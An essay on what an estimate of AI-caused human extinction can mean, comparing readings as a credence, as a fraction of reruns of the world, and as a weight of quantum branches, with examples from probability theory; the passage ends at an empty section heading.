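# Reading the probability of AI catastrophe as a share of reruns or of quantum branches

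## What a probability of AI catastrophe can mean

P(doom) is the probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among online rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning, and became widely known after AI researchers signed an open letter in 2023 about the technology's dangers. Estimates range from zero, given by the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.99%, which Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* attributes to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

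Most people who give a p(doom) mean how strongly they believe the catastrophe will happen. Others mean the share of histories that end in catastrophe. They picture these histories either as repeated runs of the world from today or as the branches into which quantum mechanics may divide the future.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Neither survival nor extinction in that decade would make Hubinger wrong, since his estimate allowed for both, with a chance of survival of almost 90%. No single outcome can confirm or refute a probability between 0 and 1, so if 10% is the right number, something other than the outcome has to make it right.

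### Credence, chance and frequency

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is usually explained in terms of betting. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that a team will win should think it fair to stake $1 for a profit of $4, because 0.2 × $4 − 0.8 × $1 = 0. Likewise, a credence of 10% in extinction corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 against, though a winning bet on extinction could never be paid out. A person's credences must be consistent with each other (those in catastrophe and in its absence must add up to 1), but on the most permissive view nothing else constrains them.

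A chance is a feature of the world and does not depend on what anyone believes. A radioactive atom has a one-half chance of decaying within its half-life, and atoms had such chances before there were physicists.

A frequency is a proportion in a series of similar cases. Cosmos Institute recounts how the merchant John Graunt went through London's parish death records in 1662 and found that roughly 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his result by redoing the sums. Frequencies are often the best evidence about chances. For example, we learn each atom's chance of decaying by observing what proportion of a sample decays.

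Credence and long-run frequency can differ even for a die. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Lohn gives 1/3 as a reasonable probability of a star on the next roll, since a third of the visible faces have one. But the die has a definite number of stars, between one and four, so the actual chance is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. Over thousands of rolls, the frequency of stars would settle near that chance. The credence of 1/3 is a sensible response to missing information, but it may not match the actual chance.

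Lohn uses the example to separate randomness (which face comes up) from ignorance (what is on the faces), and argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance. To show that a single probability hides the mixture, he splits an expert's opinion into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert who assigns these 0.25, 0.75 and 0 would state a probability of 25%. So would an expert who assigns them 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 and has almost no evidence either way. Lohn concludes that analysts should ask for more than a probability, but this leaves open what the 25% refers to.

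If determinism is true, the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens afterwards. Today's state would then already settle whether AI will kill everyone by 2036, and the chance of that event, given the complete state, would be either 0 or 1. A figure of 10% would have to express either somebody's ignorance or a chance relative to a less detailed description of the world.

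We can't easily get the probability of human extinction from past frequencies, because extinction is a one-off event. Humanity has never gone extinct, but nobody thinks this makes the probability zero. We could count similar events instead, but the result depends on which events we treat as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Extinction caused by AI might belong with new technologies that went wrong, with the extinctions of other species, or with the arrival of a more intelligent species among less intelligent ones. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried several such classes for extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070 and got starting estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Counting the events in each class doesn't show which class to use.

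This problem also arises outside AI. *how do we make uncertainty usable*, a blog post on how societies use subjective judgments, points out that even a patient with a disease that a million others catch every year differs from the average patient. The doctor can still use those million cases as a starting point, though.

This leaves three possible meanings for Hubinger's figure of 10%. As a credence, it is how strongly he believes that AI will kill everyone within the decade. As a rerun fraction, it is the proportion of reruns in which AI does so, given a stated starting point and stated facts held fixed. As a branch share, it is the total weight, relative to the present, of the future quantum branches in which AI does so. The rerun fraction and the branch share are attractive because each seems to supply the missing series of cases, and with it a fact that would make 10% right or wrong.

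### Who means what

The large majority of people who have written about the question interpret the probability as a credence. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that long-run frequencies are unsuitable because existential catastrophes can happen only once and remain unprecedented until it is too late. He instead uses what he calls an evidential sense of probability, which he says is also used in courtrooms, banks and betting shops. By the probability of an existential catastrophe he means "the credence humanity should have that it will occur", given the best evidence available.

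The word "should" there means that Ord's probability has a standard independent of the speaker, so when two people with the same evidence disagree, one of them can be mistaken. A purely personal credence has to meet little beyond the requirement of consistency. Ord does not claim to meet his standard exactly. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that readers should not take the numbers "to be completely objective" and that he means them to show the right order of magnitude.

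*What is "p(doom)"?*, on AISafety.info, an introduction to AI risk by specialists and volunteers, treats the figure as a more personal expression of uncertainty. It explains that a person who gives 20% is not reporting how often doom has occurred in similar past cases, and need not have a formal model that produced the number. A sports fan might express uncertainty in the same way by accepting 4 to 1 odds on a match between teams that have never met. The site also concedes that the figure may drift with whatever the person is thinking about, without any new evidence. Such drift would be odd if the figure measured an objective chance, but it is ordinary for a belief.

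Critics of p(doom) mostly agree that it is a subjective estimate, and they object to stating it publicly. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) responded to Hubinger that such figures are "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment", with no data or model behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has himself given a figure of 10% to 20%, and Axios quotes him as saying that people who produce such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling."

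Cosmos Institute goes further, arguing that every p(doom) is subjective and that a claim that cannot be wrong about the world conveys nothing about it. This seems too strong. A forecaster's credences can be wrong as a group. If events she gives a 17% chance happen half the time, she is badly calibrated, and listeners should discount her next 17%. Cosmos Institute grants this but replies that good calibration on elections and ceasefires, where feedback comes quickly, may not carry over to an unprecedented event. That is a fair reason to distrust the number, but the number is still informative, because a well-informed person's credence is evidence about what that person knows.

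Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that most probabilities the public meets come from an established procedure, as with rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls. When an employee of an AI lab says 20%, people therefore assume that a similar procedure produced the number. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who puts the chance of a portfolio going bust at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the guess was sincere. Popular comparisons encourage the same assumption. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Readers can easily picture one in ten of something when aircraft fly many times, but there is only one humanity.

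The writer Axio advocates the branch-share reading, basing it on a "Quantum Branching Universe", a version of the many-worlds interpretation in which every physically possible outcome occurs in some branch. *Making Sense of P(doom)*, from May 2025, applies the idea to AI. It defines the objective probability of doom as the "measure" (Axio's word for branch weight) of the quantum timelines in which doom occurs. Axio holds that this quantity is real but unknowable in practice, so decisions have to rely on a subjective probability, the best estimate that the evidence allows. Axio compares this to cancer, where a patient has an objective risk that nobody can know but still chooses treatment based on an estimate. *Objective vs. Subjective Probability* makes the same distinction for probability in general.

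Axio is less careful elsewhere. *The Physics of Harm* (2025), which is about risk in general and does not discuss AI, states flatly that a 20% chance of death "is not a mental estimate" and amounts to 0.20 real deaths across a person's future branches. But if nobody can measure the branches, any 20% that a doctor or an AI researcher quotes is a mental estimate, regardless of what it is an estimate of. The May 2025 position, which has two separate probabilities, is more defensible.

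Explicit statements of the branch reading are rare outside Axio's writing, but people often talk loosely about "worlds", which invites the same interpretation. In *what to read on the informal multi world model*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, someone asks about the way people there speak of worlds where making AI safe is relatively easy and worlds where it is really hard. One commenter replies that they should stop, because these "worlds" are possibilities, and under many-worlds physics AI might still kill everyone in every branch that descends from the present. A 90% probability of extinction guarantees survivors in a tenth of the future, by weight, if it is read as a branch share, but not if it is read as a credence.

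Published definitions of p(doom) as a fraction of reruns are even harder to find. The closest in the recent debate is in *Not Even Wrong*, where Cosmos Institute describes objective probability as what happens "when you repeat something many times", but only to say that no p(doom) is of that kind. Anyone who wants to judge the rerun interpretation therefore has to work it out from scratch first.

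### The event and the deadline

Counting reruns or branches requires a rule that classifies every possible history as a catastrophe or not. People use the word "doom" too differently for it to provide that rule. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, also allows a biological weapon that kills a large portion of the population to count as doom in its *List of p(doom) values*. Using the phrase "existential catastrophe" instead does not settle the matter, because philosophers dispute that definition too. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several definitions, including one based on lost expected value and another on the loss of humanity's potential.

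The figures in circulation differ accordingly:

| Whose figure | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in Shendruk | AI kills all humans | Within a decade of September 2026 | Over 10% |
| Hinton, in Axios | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in Axios | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Median of a group of expert forecasters, in Lohn | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

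Even careful writers can be inconsistent about which event a probability refers to. Lohn cites a group of "concerned" experts at 0.25, and describes that figure in one place as the likelihood of existential catastrophe and in another as the likelihood of extinction by 2100. If AI took permanent control but kept some humans alive, that would count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction.

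The deadline can also change when a claim is repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. A few paragraphs after quoting him, Shendruk restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. Later that month, The Irish Times used the earlier deadline in the headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

The difference is large. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% probability over ten years would mean about 1.05% a year, and the probability of catastrophe by the end of 2030 would be 1 − (1 − 0.0105)^4.3, or roughly 4%. Under the same assumption, a 10% probability by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% by September 2036. The real risk is unlikely to be constant, but however it varies, the probability of catastrophe by a later date is at least as high as by an earlier one. Some people set no date. According to *Stop talking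 about p(doom)*, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses "p(doom)" to mean the probability that AI ever kills us.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) avoids half of this trouble by stating at the start that he means only extinction by AI. The same definition suits reruns and branches, because few facts about a history are clearer than whether any humans are alive on a given date. From here on, "catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of every human being by September 2036, unless the text names another deadline. A history in which AI seizes control in 2035 and the last people die in 2040 does not count.

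## Rerunning the present: what is held fixed and what varies

If someone could rerun the world from today a thousand times, and AI killed everyone by September 2036 in a hundred of the runs, the rerun fraction would be about 10%. This description doesn't specify how the runs differ. Their outcomes can differ only if their starting conditions differ in some detail or the laws of nature involve chance.

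### The definition

In physics, a system's microstate specifies the exact position and momentum of every particle in it. Its macrostate is a coarser description, such as the temperature and pressure of the air in a room, and an enormous number of microstates are consistent with it.

A rerun fraction needs a macrostate M of the world on the start date. It also needs a starting distribution μ, the rule that says how the details M leaves open vary, and with what weights. The total weight of M is 1. The laws of motion carry each microstate x forward into a complete history. If the laws are deterministic, that history either includes the catastrophe by the deadline T or does not. The rerun fraction F is the total weight of the microstates whose histories include it:

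F = μ({x in M : the history starting from x includes the catastrophe by T})

The definition uses weights because M contains infinitely many microstates, and counting them gives no proportion. The first tenth of a line, for example, contains as many points as the whole line. The rerun fraction applies to the whole world a ratio that Johannes von Kries proposed in 1886, as Hubert recounts in *Reviving Frequentism* (2021). Von Kries proposed that the probability of an event is m(C) / (m(C) + m(C*)), where C is the set of initial conditions that bring the event about, C* is the set of those that do not, and m measures the sizes of these sets.

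If the laws themselves are chancy, a microstate does not settle what follows. It only fixes a chance p(x) that the catastrophe happens by T, and the rerun fraction is the average of these chances over M:

F = ∫ p(x) dμ(x)

Under deterministic laws p(x) is always 0 or 1, and this formula gives the same answer as the first.

An exact rerun starts from the actual microstate. If the laws are deterministic, it always repeats the actual outcome, so F is 0 or 1. Any value in between then comes from details that M leaves open. If the laws are chancy, exact reruns can end differently. Quantum physics may supply such chances or, on the many-worlds interpretation, weights for branches.

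The same fraction can therefore describe different worlds. F is 10% in each of the following three. In the first, the laws are deterministic and a tenth of M, by weight, leads to catastrophe, so exact reruns of the actual present would produce catastrophe either always or never. In the second, every microstate in M carries a 10% chance, so exact reruns would produce catastrophe a tenth of the time. In the third, half of M carries a 2% chance and the other half 18%, so exact reruns would produce catastrophe either 2% or 18% of the time.

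M also can't be too coarse. Suppose it held fixed only the temperature, density and chemical composition of every cubic millimetre of the Earth. That would fix where each person is standing, but not how the molecules in their brain are arranged. There are vastly more ways to arrange those molecules as a disordered mixture than as working neurons, so if μ gave equal weight to equal volumes of microstates, nearly everyone would be dead at the start of nearly every rerun. A usable M has to hold fixed the structure of living tissue and the contents of computer memories, which also fixes most of what people know and want on the start date. The thermal motion of molecules can still vary.

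### A toy case with three factors

In a hypothetical world, AI catastrophe happens if at least two of three factors turn out badly: the research approach that wins by 2015, who leads the laboratories by 2026, and the result of a treaty vote in 2028. Each factor has an even chance of turning out badly until it is settled, regardless of how the others turn out. In this world's actual history, the research approach turned out badly and the leadership turned out well.

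In reruns from 2010, all three factors can vary, which gives eight equally weighted combinations. Four of them contain at least two bad results, enough for catastrophe, so the fraction is 1/2. By 2016 one bad result has already happened, and one more is enough for catastrophe. Three of the four remaining combinations include one. Once the good leadership is in place in 2026, the outcome depends only on the treaty vote.

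| Start of the reruns | Already settled | Rerun fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Nothing | 1/2 |
| 2016 | Bad approach | 3/4 |
| 2026 | Bad approach, good leadership | 1/2 |
| After the 2028 vote | All three factors | 0 or 1 |

This dependence on the date is harmless. A football team's chance of winning also changes when it concedes a goal, but that doesn't mean the chance before kick-off was wrong. The fractions are also consistent. From 2010, half of the weight is on histories in which the approach turns out badly, where the later fraction is 3/4. The other half is on histories in which it turns out well, where the later fraction is 1/4 because both remaining factors would have to go badly. The average of 3/4 and 1/4 is 1/2, the fraction from 2010.

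A speaker only has to state the start date, and the right date depends on the purpose. Someone who wonders whether humanity has been unlucky so far might compare the fractions for reruns starting in 2010 and in 2016. Someone deciding how to vote on the treaty needs the fraction for reruns starting on the day of the vote.

### How much detail "the present" includes

Even with the start date fixed at 2016, the fraction of reruns that end in catastrophe depends on how the world on that date is described. If M records that several laboratories are competing to build AI but omits which research approach won, the approach varies between reruns and the fraction is 1/2. Adding the approach raises it to 3/4. If M also covers the laboratories' staff and funding, good leaders might emerge in 90% of the reruns that fit it, and the treaty vote goes well in half of those. The world avoids catastrophe only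 if both happen, so the fraction is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a complete description makes the fraction either 0 or 1.

All of these descriptions are true of the same world at the same moment, so no later event explains why their fractions differ. By contrast, the choice of leaders explained the fall from 3/4 to 1/2 between 2016 and 2026.

Roulette shows the same effect in a real system. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, modelled the wheel and ball as a deterministic system to find out how far a gambler could exploit it. According to Live Science's *Physics Knowledge Can Tilt the Odds of Roulette*, the key was knowing the ball's position and the relative speeds of ball and wheel when the croupier set them going. The casino's odds are correct for a spin described only as ordinary, but different odds are correct for the same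 spin once the description includes a gambler's measurements of the speeds.

In *Chance and Context*, the philosophers Handfield and Wilson (2013) argue that there are many chances, each relative to a body of information about the world. Two separate choices determine which chance someone is talking about: whether the information stops at a certain date, and how detailed it is. David Lewis, whose account of chance most philosophers start from, allowed every detail of the past to count. Handfield and Wilson say this assumption led him to conclude that determinism leaves only chances of 0 and 1. Relative to less detailed information, a fair coin can have a one-half chance of landing heads even in a deterministic world.

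They also require that someone who starts with the chance relative to a coarse description and then learns the finer details must arrive at the chance relative to the finer description. In the toy case, a person in 2016 who starts from 1/2 and learns that the approach turned out badly should move to 3/4. The finer chance takes precedence for anyone who knows it, so the two never conflict.

Under this rule, people should use the most detailed description they can get, but the rule doesn't specify a level of detail at which 10% would be the true probability of catastrophe.

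Handfield and Wilson suggest that ordinary talk of chance holds fixed whatever could be known, and that what counts as "could" shifts with the context. A company's unpublished AI test results would then be held fixed for its staff, who could look them up, but perhaps not for a voter. An employee's 20% and a voter's 5% could both be correct, because they would be fractions of different sets of reruns. This is a sensible way to make the fraction useful. It also brings the fraction close to Toby Ord's evidential probability, which is the credence humanity should have, given the best evidence available. The two can still differ when a fact is the same in every rerun but nobody can find it out.

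### The reference class problem again

Choosing M is a form of the reference class problem. Freitas Groff's estimates had the same problem, because they depended on which past events counted as similar to extinction by AI.

Reruns replace loosely similar events with copies of our own world, which avoids the problem only if the copies are exact. Under deterministic laws, exact copies all turn out the same way, so the share that end in catastrophe is either 0 or 1. Anyone who wants a number in between has to allow inexact copies and say which differences are acceptable. For example, a world with the same companies but different chief executives might or might not count as a rerun of 2026.

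Defenders of the rerun reading can fairly reply that its rivals have the same problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including those based on belief. He calls the versions that escape it "no-theory" theories, because they leave it obscure why probability should guide anyone's actions. A purely personal credence, for example, needs no reference class because it only has to be consistent with the person's other credences, but that consistency gives nobody else a reason to adopt it. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that calling a probability a credence doesn't help, because we still have to work out which objective considerations should constrain the credence.

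*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. That limit applies to human extinction, which is an individual case.

The best response is to treat the rerun fraction as always relative to a description of how the reruns must match our world. Once the description is given, the fraction of matching reruns that end in catastrophe is unambiguous. The phrase "the probability of catastrophe" fails to pick out a number only because it leaves the description out.

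### Reruns that nobody performs

The rerun reading, as people usually imagine it, is a form of hypothetical frequentism. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, says that on this view an attribute has probability p in a class of cases if its frequency would approach p were the class infinite. For human extinction the frequency has to be hypothetical, because there is only one actual case and the actual frequency can therefore only be 0 or 1.

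Alan Hájek attacked the view in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009). One argument, which Hubert discusses, is that there is no fact about what the imagined trials would yield. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and it lands heads. If two people disagree about how a second toss would have landed, Hájek holds that "neither of us can be right", because a chancy coin could have landed either way. It is even less clear how ten thousand unperformed reruns of 2026 to 2036 would have turned out.

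Hájek also argues that the limiting frequency in an infinite sequence depends on the sequence's order. Suppose catastrophe (C) and survival (S) alternate forever, so that the frequency of catastrophe approaches 1/2. Because there are infinitely many of each, the same reruns can be rearranged, with none left out, to repeat the pattern C, S, S. The frequency then approaches 1/3. This objection is stronger for reruns than for coin tosses, which have a natural order in time, because each rerun contains its own 2026 and none comes before another.

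Hájek's critique also covers the law of large numbers, the theorem that links probabilities to long-run frequencies. Under the theorem, the frequency in a long series will probably be close to the probability, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose there are 10,000 independent reruns, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe. By a standard inequality, the proportion ending in catastrophe has at least a 91% probability of lying between 9% and 11%. All 10,000 could still end in survival, though this is extremely unlikely. The theorem's conclusion is itself stated in terms of probability, so using it to define probability as the frequency in a long series is circular.

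The definition of F above avoids these objections because it measures the size of a set of starting states, which doesn't depend on a series of trials, their order or a limit. If the laws are deterministic, there is also a fact about where each microstate leads, whether or not anyone runs it. Hubert answers Hájek similarly, arguing that, given the initial conditions, physics determines how the coin would have landed on the second toss. If the laws are chancy, there may be no fact about how an individual rerun would end, but the second formula uses only the chances p(x). In that case F presupposes chances and cannot explain what they are.

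Steeger defends frequentism differently, by treating the infinite limit as an approximation. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows. Zero approximates this ratio well for very large spheres, even though no infinite sphere exists. Steeger argues that a limiting frequency can likewise describe a long but finite run of actual cases. This works for coins, which can be tossed many times, but a single decade happens only once, so there is no long run for the limit to approximate.

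Some frequentists would refuse to give a probability of extinction. Hubert quotes Richard von Mises, a leading twentieth-century frequentist, who said that the probability of winning a battle "has no place in our theory", because a battle does not belong to a suitable series of similar events. Von Mises compared the question to using the physicist's concept of work to calculate the work done by an actor reciting a part. On Hubert's own theory, an outcome has a probability only if the process behind it could in principle repeat forever, with uncorrelated results, and if its frequency settles at the same value in almost all possible universes. Coin tossing meets these conditions, but extinction seems not to, because humanity can go extinct only once in any universe.

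The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer take the opposite view. They combine the deterministic laws, the assumption that the universe began in a low-entropy macrostate, and a probability distribution over the microstates in that macrostate. According to Hubert, they aim to assign a number to every statement about the physical history of the world, including one-off events such as France defending its football World Cup title in 2022. Adding a description of today's world then gives the fraction of reruns that end in AI catastrophe, based on a starting distribution that comes from physics.

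Hubert doubts that such numbers mean anything physical for a single event. He imagines two coins, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and the other with 0.6. Someone tosses each coin once and then destroys it. He grants that a person should bet differently on the two coins, but finds it unclear what fact about the coins themselves the numbers describe. One possible answer is that they give the share of starting states that lead to heads, which depends only on the laws and the distribution over those states. But if another distribution would swap the two numbers, this answer helps little without a reason to prefer the original distribution.

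The toy case has the same weakness. Its fraction of 1/2 from 2026 depends entirely on assuming that the treaty vote has even odds. If μ gave a bad vote 80% of the weight, the fraction would be 4/5, and the definition of F allows that too.

### When the starting distribution hardly matters

For some systems, almost any reasonable μ gives the same answer. Michael Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, explains why with a wheel of fortune painted in equal numbers of equal-sized red and black sections, where the speed of the spin determines the colour. As the speed increases, the result alternates so rapidly between red and black that about half the speeds in any small range give red. Strevens calls this property microconstancy and the steady proportion, here one half, the strike ratio. If a third of the sections were red, the strike ratio would be a third.

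Any starting distribution over speeds then gives red a probability close to the strike ratio, as long as the distribution is smooth, meaning roughly flat across neighbouring red and black bands. Its overall shape can be anything. Suppose the range of speeds is divided into 100 equal bands, alternately black and red from slowest to fastest, and a croupier's spins become steadily more common with speed, until the fastest are twice as common as the slowest. Red then comes up about 50.2% of the time, compared with 50% if all speeds were equally common. With just two bands, black for the slower half and red for the faster, the same croupier would get red about 58% of the time.

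The condition can fail in two ways. A wobbly wheel may not have a steady proportion of red at every speed, and a trickster with very fine control could get red 75% of the time on a normal wheel by clustering spins in the red bands.

This approach goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré and others, and philosophers disagree about what kind of probability it produces. Rosenthal defines an event's probability as the proportion of starting states that lead to it, provided that the proportion is about the same in every region of starting states that is not too small, which makes the probability objective. Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, allows the starting distribution to be somebody's credences. People may begin with different credences about how fast the wheel is spun, but the physics of the wheel leads them to nearly the same credence in red. *Everettian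 probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) notes that Myrvold considers the result a hybrid, neither a pure credence nor an objective chance.

Neither version derives a probability from the physics alone. Gallow points out in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* that the method needs some probabilistic input, which he takes from the credences a reasonable person could start with. Still, ruling out only wildly uneven distributions is a much weaker requirement than choosing a single distribution.

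### Whether AI history could work like the wheel

AI history meets the condition only if tiny changes to the present would switch the outcome between catastrophe and survival, and the proportion of catastrophes is about the same throughout M. The second requirement is much harder to satisfy than the first, which is at least plausible over long enough periods because small random events can change who is born and who wins an election.

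Suppose M leaves open how much support an AI treaty has, and 60% of the microstates with weak support lead to catastrophe, compared with 20% of those with strong support. Within each group, catastrophe and survival may alternate as finely as the colours on the wheel. The overall fraction still depends on how μ divides the weight between the two groups. It is 40% if they have equal weight, 28% if weak support gets a fifth of the weight, and 52% if it gets four fifths. Sensitivity to small events doesn't remove this dependence, because it mixes the outcomes within each group without making the proportions the same in both.

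A natural remedy is to include the level of support in M, along with every other large-scale fact about the world, so that only microscopic details vary. The proportion might then be steady enough for the choice of μ not to matter. The choice would also not matter if every microstate in M led to the same outcome, since F would then be 0 or 1 under any μ. It still matters between these extremes, where large blocks of microstates lead to catastrophe and other large blocks to survival, as on the wheel with two bands.

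Human effort could produce such blocks. Many different early accidents could all end in survival if governments react by imposing strict controls, and many different starts could all end in catastrophe if companies race ahead whatever happens. These reactions are part of how the world develops after the start date, so changing them is more like changing the wheel than changing the croupier.

There is also only one AI history. Strevens's main definition requires the starting conditions in nearly all long series of actual trials to be smoothly distributed. He allows readers to drop this requirement, so that a world with only twenty coin tosses could still have a probability of heads if there were enough occasions when someone could have tossed a coin. He also notes that natural systems can generate their own starting conditions, as when one month in an ecosystem produces the start of the next.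 Those months can be trials of the same kind. AI development also generates its own starting conditions, but a month in 2036 may involve far more capable AI systems than a month in 2026, so the two may not be trials of the same kind.

Even if someone managed to compute a rerun fraction, it could be accidental. The same paper illustrates the problem with an invented country that has 200 presidents over 800 years, 20 of them with the first name James. A simple frequentist would say that a president has a 10% probability of being called James. Strevens regards the figure as an accident, because further elections would not be especially likely to produce 10% Jameses. A lawlike frequency, such as the half of coin tosses that land heads, would probably have been about the same under somewhat different circumstances. The same test applies to a rerun fraction. If it rose from 10% to 30% when the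 reruns started an hour later, with nothing important having happened in between, or when slightly different details were allowed to vary, the 10% would mostly reflect how someone had drawn the boundaries of M.

Even a fraction that passed this test would be hard to determine. Poincaré's method lets people who disagree about the starting state agree on the odds, but only if they agree on how each starting state leads to an outcome. With a wheel of fortune, they can see how the wheel is painted and watch it spin, so they can agree on the odds without agreeing on the speed of the next spin. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no agreed account of how starting states lead to outcomes. They disagree mainly about this, including whether a very capable AI system would try to seize power and whether anyone could stop it.

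## The share of quantum branches that end in catastrophe

The share of reruns that end in catastrophe depends on a starting distribution, which somebody has to choose except in special cases like the wheel of fortune. Quantum mechanics avoids this choice because the theory itself supplies the weights, which physicists have checked in many experiments. If those weights also apply to the possible futures of the world, the share of futures that end in catastrophe could be the correct value of p(doom).

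### From superposition to branches

When physicists measure an electron's spin along a chosen direction, they always get one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement, the electron can be in a superposition, a state that combines both possibilities and has a number called an amplitude for each. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down, the probabilities are 0.36 for up and 0.64 for down. If a physicist measures 1,000 electrons prepared in this state, about 360 will turn out to be up.

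Amplitudes can be negative, so unlike probabilities they can cancel. For example, a photon might have two paths to each of two detectors, A and B. At A, each path contributes an amplitude of 0.5, so the total is 1 and the photon always arrives there. At B, the contributions are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, so the photon never arrives there. If the photon took just one path or the other, each path would add 0.5² = 0.25 to the probability of each detector, and each detector would receive half the photons. While the paths interfere like this, we can't treat them as separate histories, each with its own probability.

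The interference disappears once something in the surroundings records the path. This is called decoherence, and it is hard to prevent in large objects because a single photon bouncing off an object is enough to record its position. Wallace (2007), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, gives figures for a kitten in a superposition of two positions a hundredth of a millimetre apart. The air would decohere it in about 10⁻²⁶ seconds, and sunlight in about 10⁻²¹ seconds. Observers are part of the same process. Aaronson, in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, describes an observer as a quantum system that records information about other systems, "reversibly in principle but irreversibly in practice".

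The Schrödinger equation, which describes how the electron's state changes, should also describe the measuring device and the physicist, since they are made of particles too. It implies that the measurement puts the whole laboratory into a superposition. One part, with amplitude 0.6, contains an electron with spin up and a physicist who has seen "up". The other, with amplitude 0.8, contains an electron with spin down and a physicist who has seen "down". Because of decoherence, each part develops as if the other did not exist. These parts are the branches, and their weights are the squared amplitudes, 0.36 and 0.64.

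In the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett published in 1957, both branches are real. Wallace compares them to planets, which are also worlds even though they aren't perfectly distinct or isolated. Branching also happens outside laboratories. Wallace notes that chaotic processes, in which tiny differences grow quickly, turn microscopic superpositions into large ones.

### Defining the share

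Give the branch we are in now a weight of 1. Each history that grows out of it then has a weight relative to the present, which we get by multiplying the weights of the successive branchings. The branch share of catastrophe by date T is the sum of these relative weights over the histories that include the catastrophe:

B(T) = Σ w(h), for every history h from now to T in which AI kills everyone by T

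Suppose a quantum event next year has two possible outcomes, with weights 0.36 and 0.64. Catastrophe follows in half of the futures after the first outcome, by weight, and in a quarter of those after the second. The share of branches that end in catastrophe is then 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.34.

### Why nobody can count the branches

In "AI kills everyone in 20% of branches", the 20% should be read as a share of the branches' total weight, not of their number, because counting branches gives the wrong answer even for the electron. Each measurement has one branch for up and one for down, so a count would make the two results equally likely. After 1,000 measurements there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and in nearly all of them close to half the results are up. But about 99.9% of the total weight belongs to sequences in which between 31% and 41% of the results are up, and physicists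 who run the experiment find a figure near 36%.

Wallace also argues that branches have no definite number. Decoherence is a matter of degree, so we can always describe histories more coarsely, or a little more finely if we accept slightly less complete decoherence. Neither change affects the people and objects in the histories, but both can change the number of branches enormously. If there are five branches with a weight of 0.2 each, and one ends in catastrophe, the share by count is 1 in 5. A finer description that divides each of the four survival branches into nine lowers the share to 1 in 37. One that instead divides the catastrophe branch into sixteen raises it to 16 in 20, though the total weight of catastrophe is 0.2 in every case.

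Any total number of branches depends on an assumed branching rate. *Quantum Branching Universe (QBU) Sequence Summary* (2026), a set of study notes on Axio's version of many-worlds, estimates that about 10 to the power of a billion timelines contain recognisable versions of one person over 80 years. This assumes one branching event per second. At ten per second, the exponent would be ten times as large, and there is no physical reason to prefer either rate. The notes distinguish this count from the total weight, which is always 1. So when *The Physics of Harm* equates a 20% risk with "0.20 real deaths", the 0.20 can only be a weight, not a number of deaths or of branches in which someone dies.

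Once histories have decohered, the weight of a group is very nearly the sum of its members' weights, so regrouping them barely changes the total. Any error comes from leftover interference. In the photon example, detector A has a weight of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when the path is completely recorded. If the records for the two paths still overlapped by one part in a million, interference would shift that weight by at most 0.0000005. The vagueness of branches makes the branch share imprecise in the same way, but by far too little to matter for an estimate of 10% or 20%.

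Decoherence alone doesn't settle which histories to use, though. According to Wallace, there are a huge number of other ways to divide the same quantum state into decoherent histories, and many of them contain nothing like ordinary objects. He answers that branches are patterns in the quantum state, much as a tiger is a pattern in a collection of molecules, and that we should accept the patterns that improve our explanations and predictions. This leaves the boundaries of a branch imprecise. The imprecision matters little for extinction, because the question is about people, and we can only ask it of histories that contain recognisable people.

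### Moving the deadline

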